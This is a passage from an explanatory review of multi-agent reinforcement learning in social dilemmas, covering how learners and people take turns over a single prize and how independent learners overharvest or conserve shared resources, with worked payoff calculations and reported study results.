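| Plain Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| "Win or learn fast" | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Plain Q-learning's 97% in the penalty game depended on how quickly exploration faded, and other schedules gave results as low as 0%. The learning rate was 0.9, so each estimate mostly reflected the latest payoff. This may have helped the learners avoid the trap created by averaging over many past payoffs.

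Distributed Q-learning fails when payoffs are random because it values each action by the best payoff that action has produced, even if that payoff was lucky. In the version with one random payoff, players who both choose B get either 14 or 0, for an average of 7. A player using distributed Q-learning values B at 14 and therefore prefers it to A. Hysteretic learning reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Recursive FMQ did best because it estimates how often an action produces its highest observed payoff, and moves the action's value from the average towards that maximum as the frequency rises. However, it works only in games with a single stage.

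Methods that evaluate joint actions can face a similar problem on a larger scale, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Li and colleagues show that if the errors have standard deviation σ, the average overestimate can be up to σ√(2N ln |A|) for N players with |A| actions each. With three actions each, the limit is 2.1σ for two players and 4.7σ for ten.

### When optimism is safe

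Optimism suits players with a common payoff because they all benefit from reaching the same outcome. If an action once earned a player 11, the partner also earned 11 and has an incentive to reach that outcome again. A bad result may mean that the partner was exploring or hadn't yet learned what to do, so the action is worth trying again. The main risk is mistaking a lucky payoff for a good joint action.

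When the players' payoffs differ, the partner may have no interest in repeating the outcome that was best for the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who remembers only its best payoffs values defecting at 4 and cooperating at 3. It therefore defects, and keeps defecting even if its partner never cooperates again.

Optimism can also make a learner easy to exploit. Suppose a player can take a safe payoff of 1 or trust its partner. If the partner honours that trust, both get 3. If the partner abuses it, the partner gets 4 and the player gets 0. A player who averages its payoffs will trust only if the partner honours its trust more than a third of the time. A hysteretic learner with α ten times β will continue to trust if the partner honours its trust just over once in 21 rounds. At that rate, the learner averages about 0.14 per round instead of the safe 1, while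 the partner averages 3.95.

Optimistic starting values, which helped Q-learners reach Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma, carry less of this risk because ordinary updates can correct them.

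## Taking turns at a single prize

Fixed roles can solve a coordination problem when players share a common payoff. But if only the player who claims the resource benefits from it, fixed roles leave somebody with little or nothing. Taking turns is fairer, but the players have to learn how.

### Two people and two coffee shops

In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) studied how people handle competition for a single prize, using a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time, and one of the town's two coffee shops is better. If they choose different shops, the one at the better shop gets a higher payoff than the other. If they choose the same shop, neither gets anything.

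Suppose the payoffs are 4 and 1. A single round has two equilibria without randomization, and in each, one player gets the better coffee. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to the better shop with probability 0.8, and they run into each other so often that each averages only 0.8 per round. Two players who take turns average 2.5 each.

Turn-taking needs no threats here, because a player whose turn it is to go to the worse shop gets 1 by going there and 0 by following the other player. Reaching this arrangement is difficult because each player would rather have the better coffee every day.

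Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and paired them up. Each player steered a figure on a screen towards one of two targets. One target was worth 1 cent, and the other was worth 2 or 4 cents, depending on the condition. Pairs played 60 rounds when the better target was worth 2 cents and 50 when it was worth 4. In the "ballistic" conditions, both players committed to a target before setting off. In the "dynamic" conditions, they could change direction on the way.

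On average, pairs earned about 84% of the available money in the dynamic conditions and about 70% in the ballistic ones. Pairs choosing targets at random would have earned 50% in the ballistic game. Many pairs were still far from an equal split. In the dynamic conditions, the less successful player won the larger payoff 0.69 times as often as their partner on average, and in the ballistic condition with the 4-cent target, 0.51 times as often.

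Pairs that shared fairly either took turns or had each player always go to the same side of the screen, which is also fair in the long run because the computer placed the larger payoff at the top or bottom at random. In the dynamic conditions, both players often headed for the larger payoff until one gave way. These contests were longer at first with 4 cents at stake than with 2, but a third of the way through the game they were shorter. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that higher stakes gave pairs more reason to establish a lasting convention, while pairs with less at stake could decide each round who got the larger payoff.

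### A race for the honey jar

*Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents* (Papadopoulos, 2020) extended the Battle of the Exes to more than two players. The Honey-Jar Game is a later version with the same basic rules, a single prize and no second-best option.

In *Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents' Turn-Taking*, Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla (2021) give each player its own track with start, middle and top positions. At each step, all players simultaneously choose to move up or stay. The episode ends when any player reaches the top, and all players then return to the start.

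A player who reaches the top alone gets 100. If several but not all players arrive together, each gets 100/n in one version and 100/n² in another, where n is the total number of players. If all n arrive together, nobody gets anything. Getting exactly one player to the top is the K-out-of-N problem with K = 1, except that every player wants to be that one. If the players take turns winning alone, each averages 100/n per episode.

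### Scoring the turns

Total reward doesn't show whether players take turns, because it is the same whether they alternate or one player wins every episode. Comparing the players' individual totals doesn't show it either, because two players also have equal totals if one wins the first 500 episodes and the other wins the next 500.

A measure called CALT, short for "complete alternation", looks at every window of n successive episodes. Each window gets the score

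β = (f/τ)² × [Σ (n − Y)] / [n(n − 1)],

where f is the number of different players who reach the top at least once in the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y is the number of players who arrive in a given episode. The first factor falls when the same players keep arriving, and the second falls when players tie. CALT is the average of β over all windows, and equals 1 if the players alternate perfectly.

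Suppose three players produce these six episodes: A wins, B wins, C wins, A and B tie, C wins, A wins. The first window contains one win for each player and scores 1. The second contains a win for B, a win for C and the tie. All three players reach the top, but there are four arrivals, so the first factor is (3/4)² = 0.5625. The numbers of players who stay behind are 2, 2 and 1, so the second factor is 5/6, and the window scores 0.469. The last two windows have the same counts and therefore the same score, so CALT, the average over the four windows, is 0.602. The measure isn't perfect, since the third window scores as much as the second even though C wins alone twice in it and no other player wins alone.

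The right baseline for a CALT score is the score of players who act at random, because they also take turns some of the time. Two players who move or stay with equal probability tie in 5/27 of episodes, or about 19%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Their CALT is about 0.48, and a simulation of 10,000 random episodes gave 0.486. A CALT of 0.3 is therefore below the random baseline and does not mean that players are 30% of the way from no coordination to perfect alternation.

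The table compares several ways for two players to behave. The values for random play and the fixed patterns follow from the rules.

| Two players | Share of the prize money earned | CALT |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Act at random | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Learn by Q-learning | at most 0.68 | 0.32 |
| One always wins | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Always tie | 0 | 0 |

The Q-learners alternated poorly and earned a low total reward. These are separate failures, since a pair in which one player always wins alternates poorly but does not earn a low total reward.

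### Learning to do worse than chance

The Q-learners played in groups of two, three, five, eight and ten. Each learner had its own table and could not communicate with the others. The tables initially contained no turn-taking plan, whereas MEGA's list of strategies includes alternating between two solutions. The learning rate was 0.3 and the discount factor 0.999. The share of random moves fell steadily from 90% to 0.4%. Larger groups trained longer, from 1,000 episodes for two players to 385,281 for ten. Some learners saw only the players' positions, while others also saw who had won the previous episode.

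With two players, learners who saw the previous winner had a CALT of 0.322, against 0.486 for random play. With three players it was 0.146 against 0.359, and with five it was 0.062 against 0.243. With ten players, their score was about 57% below that of random play. In groups of up to five, learners who saw only positions did almost as badly.

During training, alternation improved at first and then declined as exploration faded. It fell below the level of random play well before training ended.

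Across all group sizes and versions, the learners earned between 5.4% and 67.7% of the prize money. Random play earns 81% with two players and at least 74% with three, so learners in groups of two or three earned less than they would have by acting at random. With ten players, random play earns 22% to 44%, depending on the payoff for ties. A single player who always won would have collected all the prize money, so the shortfall must have come from ties or episodes without a winner.

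With three or more players, letting one player win alone is not an equilibrium of a single episode, because another player can gain by tying. For example, with three players and the larger tie payoffs, a second player who arrives at the same time as the first gets 33 instead of nothing. There is an equilibrium in which all players but one arrive together. With ten players and the smaller tie payoffs, the nine who tie earn 9 in total instead of 100. With two players, the one about to lose gets nothing whether it stays back or ties, so it has no immediate reason to stay out of the way.

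Earlier runs of the game had looked much better. Papadopoulos estimated that some groups reached about 80% of perfect alternation. Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla reported a five-player run with alternation equivalent to 3.3 players rotating perfectly while the others never reached the top. On CALT, the later group of five was equivalent to only 1.25 players, and random play to about 2.5. Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla compared their run with perfect alternation but not with random play, so it's hard to tell how much of their result came from learning. It's also unclear why the two results differ so much.

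### What the players see, and where their value stops

One explanation for the poor alternation is that the reward for yielding comes several episodes later, too late for a Q-learner to connect it to yielding. Discounting cannot be the reason, because with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 50 steps away keeps 95% of its value, and an episode can be as short as two steps.

Learners who see only positions cannot take turns once each has settled on one action for every combination of positions. Every episode starts from the same positions, so every episode plays out the same way and the same player or group wins. Training longer or valuing the future more does not change this.

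Learners who see only positions can reach a CALT of at most 1/n² with settled policies, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.111 for three and 0.016 for eight. They would therefore score below random play even if they found a policy that earned all the prize money. In practice they scored 0.134 with three players and 0.025 with eight, slightly above these limits. Exploration and policy changes during training can explain the excess.

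With three players, a deep Q-network scored 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the tabular learners and 0.359 for random play. Like the tabular learners, the network received only positions as input, so this check doesn't settle whether a more powerful learner would do better.

Learners who see the previous winner can rotate, even though they remember only one episode and a full rotation takes ten. If they follow a fixed order, they can work out whose turn is next from who won last. Their short memory therefore does not explain their failure to take turns.

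One possible reason independent learners fail to take turns is the way Q-learning treats the end of an episode. In the standard method for games with separate episodes, the last update counts only the final reward, because the method assumes that nothing follows. A player who lets another win therefore values that outcome at zero. No discount factor can change this, because it would multiply a future value of zero. A player who could see the previous winner would know whose turn it was but would still have no reason to yield.

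The alternative is to add the discounted value of the next episode to the last update of the current one. As on the microgrid, looking further ahead doesn't help without memory, because players who see only positions start the next episode in the same state regardless of who just won. To learn that yielding is worthwhile, a player needs both a memory of the previous episode and an update that includes the value of the next one.

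In the small groups, seeing the previous winner made almost no difference. This could be because value stopped at the end of each episode, but the run with two players may also have been too short to show an effect. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.999, a table entry needs about 1/(0.3 × 0.001) ≈ 3,300 updates to move 63% of the way to the value of a steady stream of rewards, and the two players trained for only 1,000 episodes.

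### Two Q-learners that did take turns

*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) used the original Battle of the Exes. Its two Q-learners also had separate tables, but their state included the outcome of the previous round: the higher payoff, the lower payoff or a tie. In the ballistic version, each round is a single action that leads directly to the next round's state, so the usual Q-learning update carries value from round to round. These learners therefore had both things needed to learn that yielding is worthwhile, a memory of the previous outcome and an update that counts later payoffs.

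Independent learners could always learn to take turns in this version of the Battle of the Exes if the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted more than 100,000 episodes. People need about 25 episodes, according to Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla. The learners in the Honey-Jar Game had a suitable discount factor and learning rate, but only a hundredth of the training. They also got nothing for yielding, whereas a player who yields in the Battle of the Exes gets the lower payoff.

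The high discount factor can't be necessary to keep turn-taking going, because yielding already gives a higher payoff than a tie in the same round. It probably matters for establishing turn-taking in the first place. If one player always wins, the other has to give up its lower payoff for some rounds to contest the better shop. This is worthwhile only if the losing player sufficiently values the turns it may get later.

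In the dynamic version, the learners kept switching direction, which delayed the decision and made episodes longer and longer. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla had to limit the length of an episode, and gave both players zero if they ran out of time. When they raised the discount factor to 0.99, turn-taking disappeared. People, by contrast, coordinated better when they could react to each other during a round.

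### Disliking being behind

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then changed how the learners experienced their rewards. A player that had recently earned less than its partner valued its reward less:

U = r − κ × max(0, R_other − R_own)

Here r is the player's actual reward, each R is a player's total over the last two rounds, and κ sets how much the player dislikes being behind. They call this loss aversion. They also tried a version in which players also disliked being ahead, but less strongly.

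Suppose the payoffs are 4 and 1, κ is 0.5, and one player always wins. Over two rounds, the winner earns 8 and the loser earns 2. The loser's reward of 1 therefore gives it a utility of 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, which is worse than the zero it would get from constant ties, so it has a reason to start contesting the better shop. If the players take turns, each earns 5 over any two rounds and neither loses any utility. Comparing totals over two rounds matters because comparing single rounds would also penalize a player for yielding on the other's turn.

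Loss aversion made turn-taking appear sooner. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla trained 100 pairs for 10,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9, well below what the unmodified learners needed. When they raised κ from 0 to 0.5, fairness approached 1 in both the ballistic and dynamic versions, and they no longer saw learners putting off the decision.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's fairness score divides the number of times the less successful player won the higher payoff by the number for the other player. A pair in which nobody ever wins also scores 1. Some pairs did tie forever, so a high score alone is weaker evidence of alternation than a record of who won each round. The learners also had to know each other's rewards, which independent learners normally don't. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla suggest that loss aversion may explain why people start taking turns so quickly, but their experiment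 tested only programs.

### Giving way on the road

In the Battle of the Exes, yielding costs a player nothing if the other is already going to the better shop. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005), in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, studied a harder case in which it does. Two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road every day, and receive these payoffs:

| | Other takes freeway | Other takes side road |
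|---|---|---|
| **Freeway** | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| **Side road** | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

The freeway is better for each driver whatever the other does, so in the equilibrium of a single round both take it and get 0. If they take turns on the freeway, each averages (300 − 100)/2 = 100. To do this, a driver has to accept a loss of 100 on one day and trust the other to give up the freeway in turn.

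Helbing and colleagues had 24 pairs of people play at least 300 rounds. They told the players that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions", but didn't tell them to alternate. In most pairs, both players began by taking the freeway, and 17 pairs eventually learned to alternate consistently. Early attempts to alternate often failed because a driver who has just had the freeway can earn more by taking it again.

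The pairs that failed tended to include a player who rarely changed routes. To start alternating, the players must swap routes in the same round. If player 1 changes routes in a fraction r₁ of rounds and player 2 in a fraction r₂, the expected wait for the first swap is about 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. The wait is 50 rounds if both change 20% of the time, and 800 if both change 5% of the time. For four players who each change 20% of the time, the wait for a suitable swap is about 1,700 rounds.

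Experience helped much more than one might expect from the formula. When Helbing and colleagues combined two pairs who had already learned to alternate, the four players always established cooperation quickly. Groups of four without this experience rarely managed it within 300 rounds. Much of the difficulty was therefore in discovering that they could take turns.

A simple learning rule can also discover it. The program keeps one response for each situation, which consists of the route it has just taken and the number of players on the freeway. When a situation comes up again, it compares its average payoff since the last time with its average over the past two rounds. If the first is lower, it reverses its response. It also reverses responses at random with probability

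ν = 0.25 × (100 − P) / 300,

where P is its recent average payoff, 100 is the average from taking turns, and 300 is the difference between the best and worst average payoffs for the group. Two programs that both keep taking the freeway earn 0, so each reverses a response at random about 8% of the time. Once they alternate and average 100, ν is zero and they stop experimenting.

In simulations, pairs of these programs began on the freeway and learned to alternate within a few hundred rounds, much as people did. Cooperation emerged only when they experimented with random changes. The Q-learners in the Honey-Jar Game also experimented, but on a fixed schedule that ended whether or not they had found a way to take turns. The route-choice programs kept experimenting for as long as they were earning less than they could. However, the designer had to tell them how much taking turns would earn, which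 an ordinary Q-learner doesn't know.

The same rule worked in two simulated versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In both, each player got 0 for mutual cooperation, −200 for mutual defection, and −300 for cooperating alone. When a lone defector got 100, the programs learned to cooperate in every round. When it got 500, they learned to take turns defecting, which averages 100 each per round, compared with 0 for steady cooperation.

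## Harvesting a resource that can run out

The honey jar and the better coffee shop were available again every round, whatever the players had done before, but fish, pasture and groundwater recover only if users leave some behind. To conserve them, a player has to hold back at the right moments over hundreds of steps, so cooperation becomes a property of its whole policy rather than of a single choice.

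### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) first studied a simpler problem, in which the resource is scarce but always comes back. In their Gathering game, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a fixed number of steps. The players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

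Each player had its own deep Q-network, saw only part of the grid, and trained for 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how slowly the apples returned and how long a tagged player stayed away. The players fired often when apples were scarce or absences were long, and much less when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

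Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies from the plentiful settings with aggressive ones from the scarce settings to find out what kind of dilemma this was. Most of the dilemmas they found had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive players keep tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

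More patient learners were more aggressive in Gathering, where tagging takes time now but increases reward later. This is the reverse of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience makes cooperation possible.

Larger neural networks also made the players more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, which is harder to learn than hunting alone. Larger networks led to more cooperation in this game. So whether learners cooperate depends partly on which behaviour is easier to learn, which a table of payoffs doesn't show.

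### When the last apple is gone

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which players can destroy the resource. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Forever |
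| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 10 steps |

An episode lasts about 1,000 steps, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. The players again have a beam, and this time a single hit removes a player for 25 steps.

Individual rewards reveal little about the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that researchers still use. For N players, T steps and Rᵢ apples collected by player i, they are:

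- Efficiency is the number of apples that the group collects per step, Σ Rᵢ / T.
- Equality is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σ Rᵢ), which equals 1 if everyone collects the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which the players collect their apples.
- Peace is the average number of players in the game at any step, leaving out those serving a time-out.

For example, if two players collect 30 and 10 apples in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 0.04 and equality is 0.75. Sustainability is about 500 if they harvest at an even pace, but about 50 if they take every apple in the first 100 steps. If each player spends 25 steps in time-out, peace is 1.95.

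The learners, again independent deep Q-networks, went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, they wandered and picked apples when they came across them. The stock stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to its peak. The players also learned not to use the beam, since it brought them nothing.

The learners then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

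The recovery began around episode 1,500, when players learned to tag rivals and take the apples themselves if apples were scarce. They gradually started doing this even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels because fewer players were harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues removed the tagging beam, sustainability ended up much lower. Wu and Silva (2026) observe in *Gossip Agents* that the players saved the resource by excluding one another rather than by voluntary restraint.

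The group could still have earned more. After 3,000 episodes, a player did better with a policy that used the beam, no matter how many others used it. Everyone would therefore use it in equilibrium, even though the group earned the most when seven players did not.

Players can also exclude others by guarding territory. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve players use the beam. This player guarded a small area, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who generally stripped the rest of the map. A learner alone on a small map also came close to the best possible harvesting policy. The algorithm could therefore learn restraint when the learner itself would get the regrown apples.

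Private territories made the results less equal. Inequality was higher on maps where each walled region had a single entrance. On these maps, the first player to learn to guard a region collected far more than the others for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all regions were equally rich, but not when one region had denser apples. When the regions had several entrances or no walls, the first player to learn gained no lasting advantage.

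### Why take the last apple?

A small example shows how sharing a patch can remove the reason to wait. One apple is left. If everyone leaves it alone for a round, the patch grows enough for each player to take one apple in the next round and still leave one behind, and the players can repeat this forever. If anyone takes the last apple, the patch dies. The discount factor is 0.9 per round.

A player that has the patch to itself gets 1 by taking the apple. If it waits, it gets an apple every second round, which is worth

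0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7.

Waiting is clearly better. Now let other players share the patch, and let p be the probability that none of them takes the last apple in a given round. The value of waiting, V, becomes

V = p × 0.9 × (1 + 0.9V), so V = 0.9p / (1 − 0.81p).

If there is one other player and it takes the last apple 10% of the time, p is 0.9 and waiting is still worth about 3.0. Taking the apple is worth 0.95, assuming a coin toss decides who gets it when both players reach for it. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the other player takes the apple about half the time.

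With eleven other players who each take the apple 10% of the time, p falls to 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. Waiting is then worth 0.38, while taking the apple is worth 0.60 even after allowing for ties. The apple grows back as well as it did in the two-player case, and each neighbour is just as restrained, so taking it now is better only because somebody else probably will.

In this example, restraint resembles hunting the stag, since it is the best choice if everyone else is restrained too. It is less clear whether the same holds for trained players. In *SocialJax*, a set of fast simulated games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a player on an open harvest map does better by showing restraint if all the others do, and that one greedy player is enough to do severe damage. But in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found that players in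 their version always did better by being greedy, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both groups compared a few trained policies on different maps, so the answer probably depends on how the restrained policies respond to a greedy player.

### How much the players must share

Willis and colleagues then measured how far the players' incentives have to change before selfish learners become cooperative. Their players agree in advance to exchange a fixed part of their rewards. Each of n players keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that player i ends up with

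R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ.

Suppose one player in a group of seven can take an apple, but doing so leaves each of the other six with half an apple less. Without sharing, the player gains one apple. If everyone keeps one third of their apples and splits the rest equally among the others, the player gains 1/3 from its own apple and loses 1/9 for each of the three apples the others no longer get, so it breaks even. If everyone keeps less than a third, taking the apple makes the player worse off.

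Each player had its own network with some memory and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Willis and colleagues started with one player on a harvest map with six patches and gradually added players. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven ate all the apples. With more players, each bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

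They then lowered s in steps while these selfish groups of seven continued to learn. They did the same in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. The table shows the group's average total reward at the end of training.

| Share of its own reward each player keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
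| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate that players had to give away about 70% of their rewards to reach full cooperation in Commons Harvest, and slightly more in Clean Up. The threshold for the share they could keep was between 0.29 and 0.33 in the first game and between 0.25 and 0.29 in the second. In one Clean Up run, a player became a full-time cleaner, picked no apples, and received only a share of the rewards from the apples others picked.

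These thresholds apply to groups that have already learned to be selfish. Players that had only trained alone before meeting the others learned to cooperate while keeping somewhat more of their rewards, although they took longer. How much sharing a group needs therefore depends partly on how its players were trained beforehand.

Guo and colleagues tested reward sharing on three harvest maps. The columns show how much weight a player gives another player's reward relative to its own.

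| Map | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

In these terms, the threshold in Willis and colleagues' harvest game lies between 0.33 and 0.4. This is consistent with the results on Guo and colleagues' open map, where the large improvement comes between 0.25 and 0.5. Rooms reduced how much sharing players needed, probably because a greedy player has to find its way into the second room before stripping it. But rooms alone did not help selfish players, who did equally badly on all three maps. On the open map, selfish players left an average of 0.9 apples, while players with a common reward left 23.7.

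Guo and colleagues trained players both with separate networks and with one shared network, but their main learning curves come from the shared network. Willis and colleagues used separate networks throughout, so their results are better evidence about independent learners.

Other recent work changes the rewards less directly. Wu and Silva's players form opinions of those they see behaving well or badly and average them with the opinions of nearby players. These opinions shape each player's reputation, which affects its reward. In Harvest, spreading opinions this way raised the rewards from the environment and made the players more peaceful and their harvesting more sustainable.

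Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used a program to learn part of the reward from 500 recorded games between random players. They ranked the games by how well the group coped with a sudden loss of apples, then fitted a reward function that favours the better games. Two players who received this reward in addition to their own apples ate the last apple in only 13.2% of test games. The best version used features the researchers chose by hand, such as the number of apples left and each player's distance from the nearest one.

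### A fishing calendar with no meaning

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, left the rewards alone and gave the players a clock. Their game is a fishery with 2 to 64 players. At each step, a player chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is normally

catch = effort × s / (2S),

where s is the current stock and S is the level at which the stock would settle without fishing. Fish are therefore easier to catch when there are more of them. If x fish remain after everyone has fished, the next stock is

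s′ = x e^(1 − x/S).

A stock that fishing has reduced to half of S, for example, recovers to 82% of S in one step.

Danassis and colleagues controlled scarcity with a number M. At M = 1, the stock just survives if everyone always fishes at full effort. With their settings, M also equals the average effort the stock can withstand, so at M = 0.5 the players have to keep their average effort below 50%. If M is below about 0.63, one step of full effort by everyone wipes out the stock.

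Each player learned separately with PPO and observed only its own effort and catch from the previous step, not the stock or the other players. In one condition, it also observed a number that was unrelated to the fish and cycled through a fixed range, like the days of the week.

Across all the settings tested, this signal raised the players' total catch by 258% on average. The largest gain was 3,306%, or 34 times the catch without the signal. Gains can be this large because groups without the signal sometimes destroyed the stock and caught very little. On average, the signal also widened the range of M in which players kept the stock alive by 46%. When fish were truly scarce, groups of 32 or 64 kept the stock alive only with the signal. The signal improved the catch by less than 10% once fish were abundant.

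The players used the signal to take turns. In a group of four at M = 0.5, players 1 and 3 fished when the signal was 1 or 3, and players 2 and 4 fished when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with an average effort of about 40%. When two players had a signal with three values, one fished on the first value, the other fished on the second, and both rested on the third.

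Players who cannot talk or see each other can coordinate their actions only through a shared signal. If eight players at M = 0.5 each fish at full effort 40% of the time, choosing when to fish independently, their average effort is low enough to sustain the stock. But seven or eight of them will fish together in about 0.85% of steps, which wipes out the stock at once. The chance of this happening at least once in 500 steps is almost 99%. With a signal that has eight values, each player can fish on three of them, arranged so that exactly three players fish at each step and the stock is never wiped out this way.

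The players could get the same catch without the signal if all eight fished steadily at 37.5% effort, but the signal makes good patterns easier to find. Danassis and colleagues proved that a single owner who wants the largest total catch should always use either full effort or none. An owner needs to see the stock to time this well, but the signal, which acts as a shared clock, at least lets all the players rest at the same time.

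The number of signal values doesn't need to match the number of players. For 32 players under moderate scarcity, a signal with 16 values raised the total catch by 263%, and one with 48 values by 474%. But the results depended heavily on the algorithm, as Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policy in any setting with DDPG, another policy-gradient method, with or without the signal.

### Incentives, exploration or perception?

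The signal didn't change anyone's payoffs, so bad incentives can't be the only reason that players without it overfished. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that incentives are the only cause. They trained independent learners in the commons game with two algorithms. Deep Q-networks went through the same phases as in 2017, including the recovery, but independent PPO learners stayed in the tragedy phase however long they trained and whatever settings the researchers chose. The game and the rewards were the same, so the difference came from the learning method.

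Caftory and colleagues suspect the cause is how PPO uses experience. It learns only from recent games, so once everyone overharvests, it no longer has examples of what a healthy stock is worth. A deep Q-network also learns from stored older games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed pool of partners kept the learners' experience varied in a different way. Caftory and colleagues trained a shared reward function on pairs of episodes, ranked by a measure such as efficiency, but didn't test their explanation by giving PPO a store of old games. One version learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others around it, and players trained with these learned rewards escaped the tragedy. But the remedy both changed the players' incentives and used older episodes, so it's unclear whether the original players lacked the right incentives or the older experience.

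In one of Willis and colleagues' games, poor exploration looked like a conflict of interest. Five players can eat red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to the eater, or green mushrooms, which give 0.4 to every player. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Even a selfish player does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms, because the others then eat more of them too. This benefit comes many steps later, and PPO learners that started in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms. Making them share rewards did not help, and they learned the value of green mushrooms only when Willis and colleagues added the players one at a time.

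*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals in a network who can contribute to small overlapping pools. Each pool grows, and a planner then divides it among its members. When every member got an equal share, cooperation fell to nearly zero. When shares were proportional to contributions, about half of the individuals cooperated, but inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (0 means perfect equality). A trained planner achieved almost full cooperation with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

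This planner could observe the whole network, and its only objective was to raise average wealth. It still failed in all eight training runs when it learned from scratch, but it succeeded in seven of eight when it began by imitating simple hand-written rules. The individuals in this model copy successful neighbours instead of learning by reinforcement, so the result is evidence about the planner's exploration, not theirs.

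Limited perception is the hardest cause to isolate. Players can exhaust a resource even when they see all of it. In a four-player version of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' game with a full view of the map, ordinary PPO learners ate the last apple in 25 of 50 games, compared with 6 of 50 for players with the learned reward. Random players ate it in every game, whereas the beginners in the 2017 study, who also acted randomly, left the stock healthy.

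Memory hasn't reliably made up for a narrow view, though in principle it could. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), players with a partial view of a harvest map collected less when their networks had memory than when their networks had none. Doubling the training time barely changed this for most versions, and one version collapsed into players fighting each other with beams.

None of these studies varies incentives, exploration and perception separately in the same game, and changing one can change another. For example, when players share their rewards, they leave more apples on the map, which gives them more chances to learn what a healthy stock is worth. Better incentives may therefore work partly through this extra experience.
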